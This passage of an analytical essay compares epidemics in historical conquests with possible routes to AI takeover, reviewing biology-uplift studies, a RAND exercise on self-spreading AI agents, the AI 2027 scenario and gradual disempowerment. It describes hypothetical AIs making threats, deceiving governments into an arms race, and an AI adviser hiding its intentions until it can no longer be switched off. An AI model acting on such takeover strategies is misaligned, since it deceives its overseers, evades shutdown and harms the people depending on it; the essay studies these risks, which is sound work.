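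A threat might also be useful to an AI that would harm itself too much by carrying it out. At Fort Astoria in 1811, McDougall claimed to have smallpox in a bottle and never had to open it. But an AI that made such a threat would reveal its intentions while people could still switch it off.

### What AI can do in biology now

In the first half of 2026, two studies tested how much large language models, the systems behind chatbots, help people with little training in biology. Their results were very different.

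Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, novices using the models scored 28 percent and experts without them averaged 22 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55 to 61 percent by themselves.

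*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

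So few people succeeded that the trial cannot rule out a substantial effect. The result is consistent with the models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time. People with language models did get further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though that estimate is also uncertain.

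Participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some tasks, which made success easier than in a real attempt. But most participants were undergraduates, and they used models from mid-2025. The models often gave them wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of a study of the transcripts by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Better models could give more accurate advice, so the trial may understate what current systems can do. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

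Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google nevertheless all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. This doesn't conflict with the trial's result, since being unable to rule out a danger is weaker than having shown that it exists.

None of this evidence directly measures what an AI acting for itself could do. An AI attempting a takeover might rely on skilled people it had hired or deceived, or on automated laboratories. In October 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* noted that there was no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project or running unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous organism.

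### Self-spreading software

Malicious software can copy itself between computers, much as a virus passes between people, and it can cross the world far faster than smallpox crossed Mexico. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, might spread the same way and change their methods when defenders blocked them. Someone could release them on purpose, or a developer could lose control of them. In the second case, the damage would be unplanned, as the epidemics were, and a different AI might benefit from it.

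*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise built around such a crisis. In four sessions, participants played senior American officials responding to a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through the world's computer networks with no known motive. Many participants thought the government could not cope with an attack like this and would need backup systems for essential infrastructure.

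Their preferred response depended heavily on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and these responses were incompatible. Self-spreading software could therefore cause further harm by setting governments against one another, much as Barnett thought the epidemics divided the Aztecs and Incas. However, the exercise tested how people respond to a crisis. Its designers assumed that the agents could spread, so it provides no evidence that real agents could.

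This candidate is weakest on one-sidedness, because an attack on power grids and networks would damage what an AI needs as well as what people need. An AI could try to spare its own data centres, but people could also shut down networks deliberately, and that might hurt the AI more than it hurt them. The disruption could then favour the defenders, as yellow fever did in the Caribbean.

Current systems fall well short of the scenario in the exercise. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would need to be much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. But Axios adds that some agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously.

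Even if such agents began to coordinate in ways their developers did not intend, they would not necessarily spread like an epidemic. Smallpox spread without anyone trying to spread it, whereas agents would have to break into each new system.

### Conflict that an AI could exploit

Kokotajlo suspected that disease helped the conquistadors mainly by causing disorder, which has many other causes. In his 2020 talk, he said that an AI takeover would realistically be "mostly not military". An AI could instead gain power by helping some people against others, as Cortés did with the Tlaxcalans. If the AI only took advantage of a war that people had started for their own reasons, the war would help the AI without the AI having planned it.

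In *AI 2027*, AI systems worsen the conflict between the US and China. The American system persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese systems make the same case to Beijing about the US. Both governments then hand over factories and weapons to AI because they fear falling behind. The two sides' systems later negotiate a peace agreement that puts a single successor AI, loyal to neither country, in charge. This path to takeover avoids the dependence objection because it requires almost no deaths.

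An actual war between great powers would be far less convenient for an AI. Vermeer's team thought even a full-scale nuclear war would probably leave human survivors, but it could destroy the power stations and chip factories an AI relied on. The most useful conflict for an AI would therefore be an arms race or limited war that made governments depend on it without destroying its hardware. A conflict could also end suddenly if both sides realised the AI was a common enemy.

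Conflict is also a poor substitute for the epidemics in one respect, because the conquerors already benefited from conflict among local people. The Tlaxcalans had sided with Cortés before smallpox reached them, and the East India Company exploited divisions in Bengal without help from any epidemic. If conflict among people is enough for an AI to take over, that supports Kokotajlo's main argument, that disease was unnecessary, more than his fallback argument.

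### Gradual dependence on AI

People might also lose control without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that ordinary incentives could steadily reduce human influence over the economy, the state and other institutions, even without an openly hostile AI or a single breakthrough. A company or government that refused to use AI might fall behind one that used it, so competition could spread dependence on AI.

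*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. In the pathway it describes, widespread use of AI puts people out of work until they cannot afford basic necessities. Dependence on AI could therefore threaten people's access to food as well as their leaders' authority.

This candidate has more of the five properties than any other. The dependence objection does not apply to it, because the AI would need its human workers less each year rather than lose them in a sudden disaster. But the change would be slower than the epidemics, so people might have years to notice their growing dependence on AI and limit it.

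The gradual loss of human influence described in "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.) may be the wrong kind of event for the analogy, because it need not involve an attacker. In Mexico, Cortés had a small force and a plan, and the epidemic made his attack more effective. Hawaii is a closer parallel, since planters imported so many workers that Hawaiians were a minority in their own kingdom before the coup that ended it.

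*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war or pandemic that stopped chip production could interrupt that progress. People might then regain control, or find that they could no longer run essential services themselves.

*AI 2027* shows how dependence could serve an attacker. In its scenario, senior American officials rely so heavily on their AI adviser by late 2027 that losing it would feel disabling. The adviser could attempt an open coup then, but people might still be able to switch it off, so it waits and continues to give useful advice. When smallpox killed Cuitláhuac, the Aztecs knew they had lost their emperor and chose another, whereas the officials in the scenario keep their posts and do not realise they have lost control.
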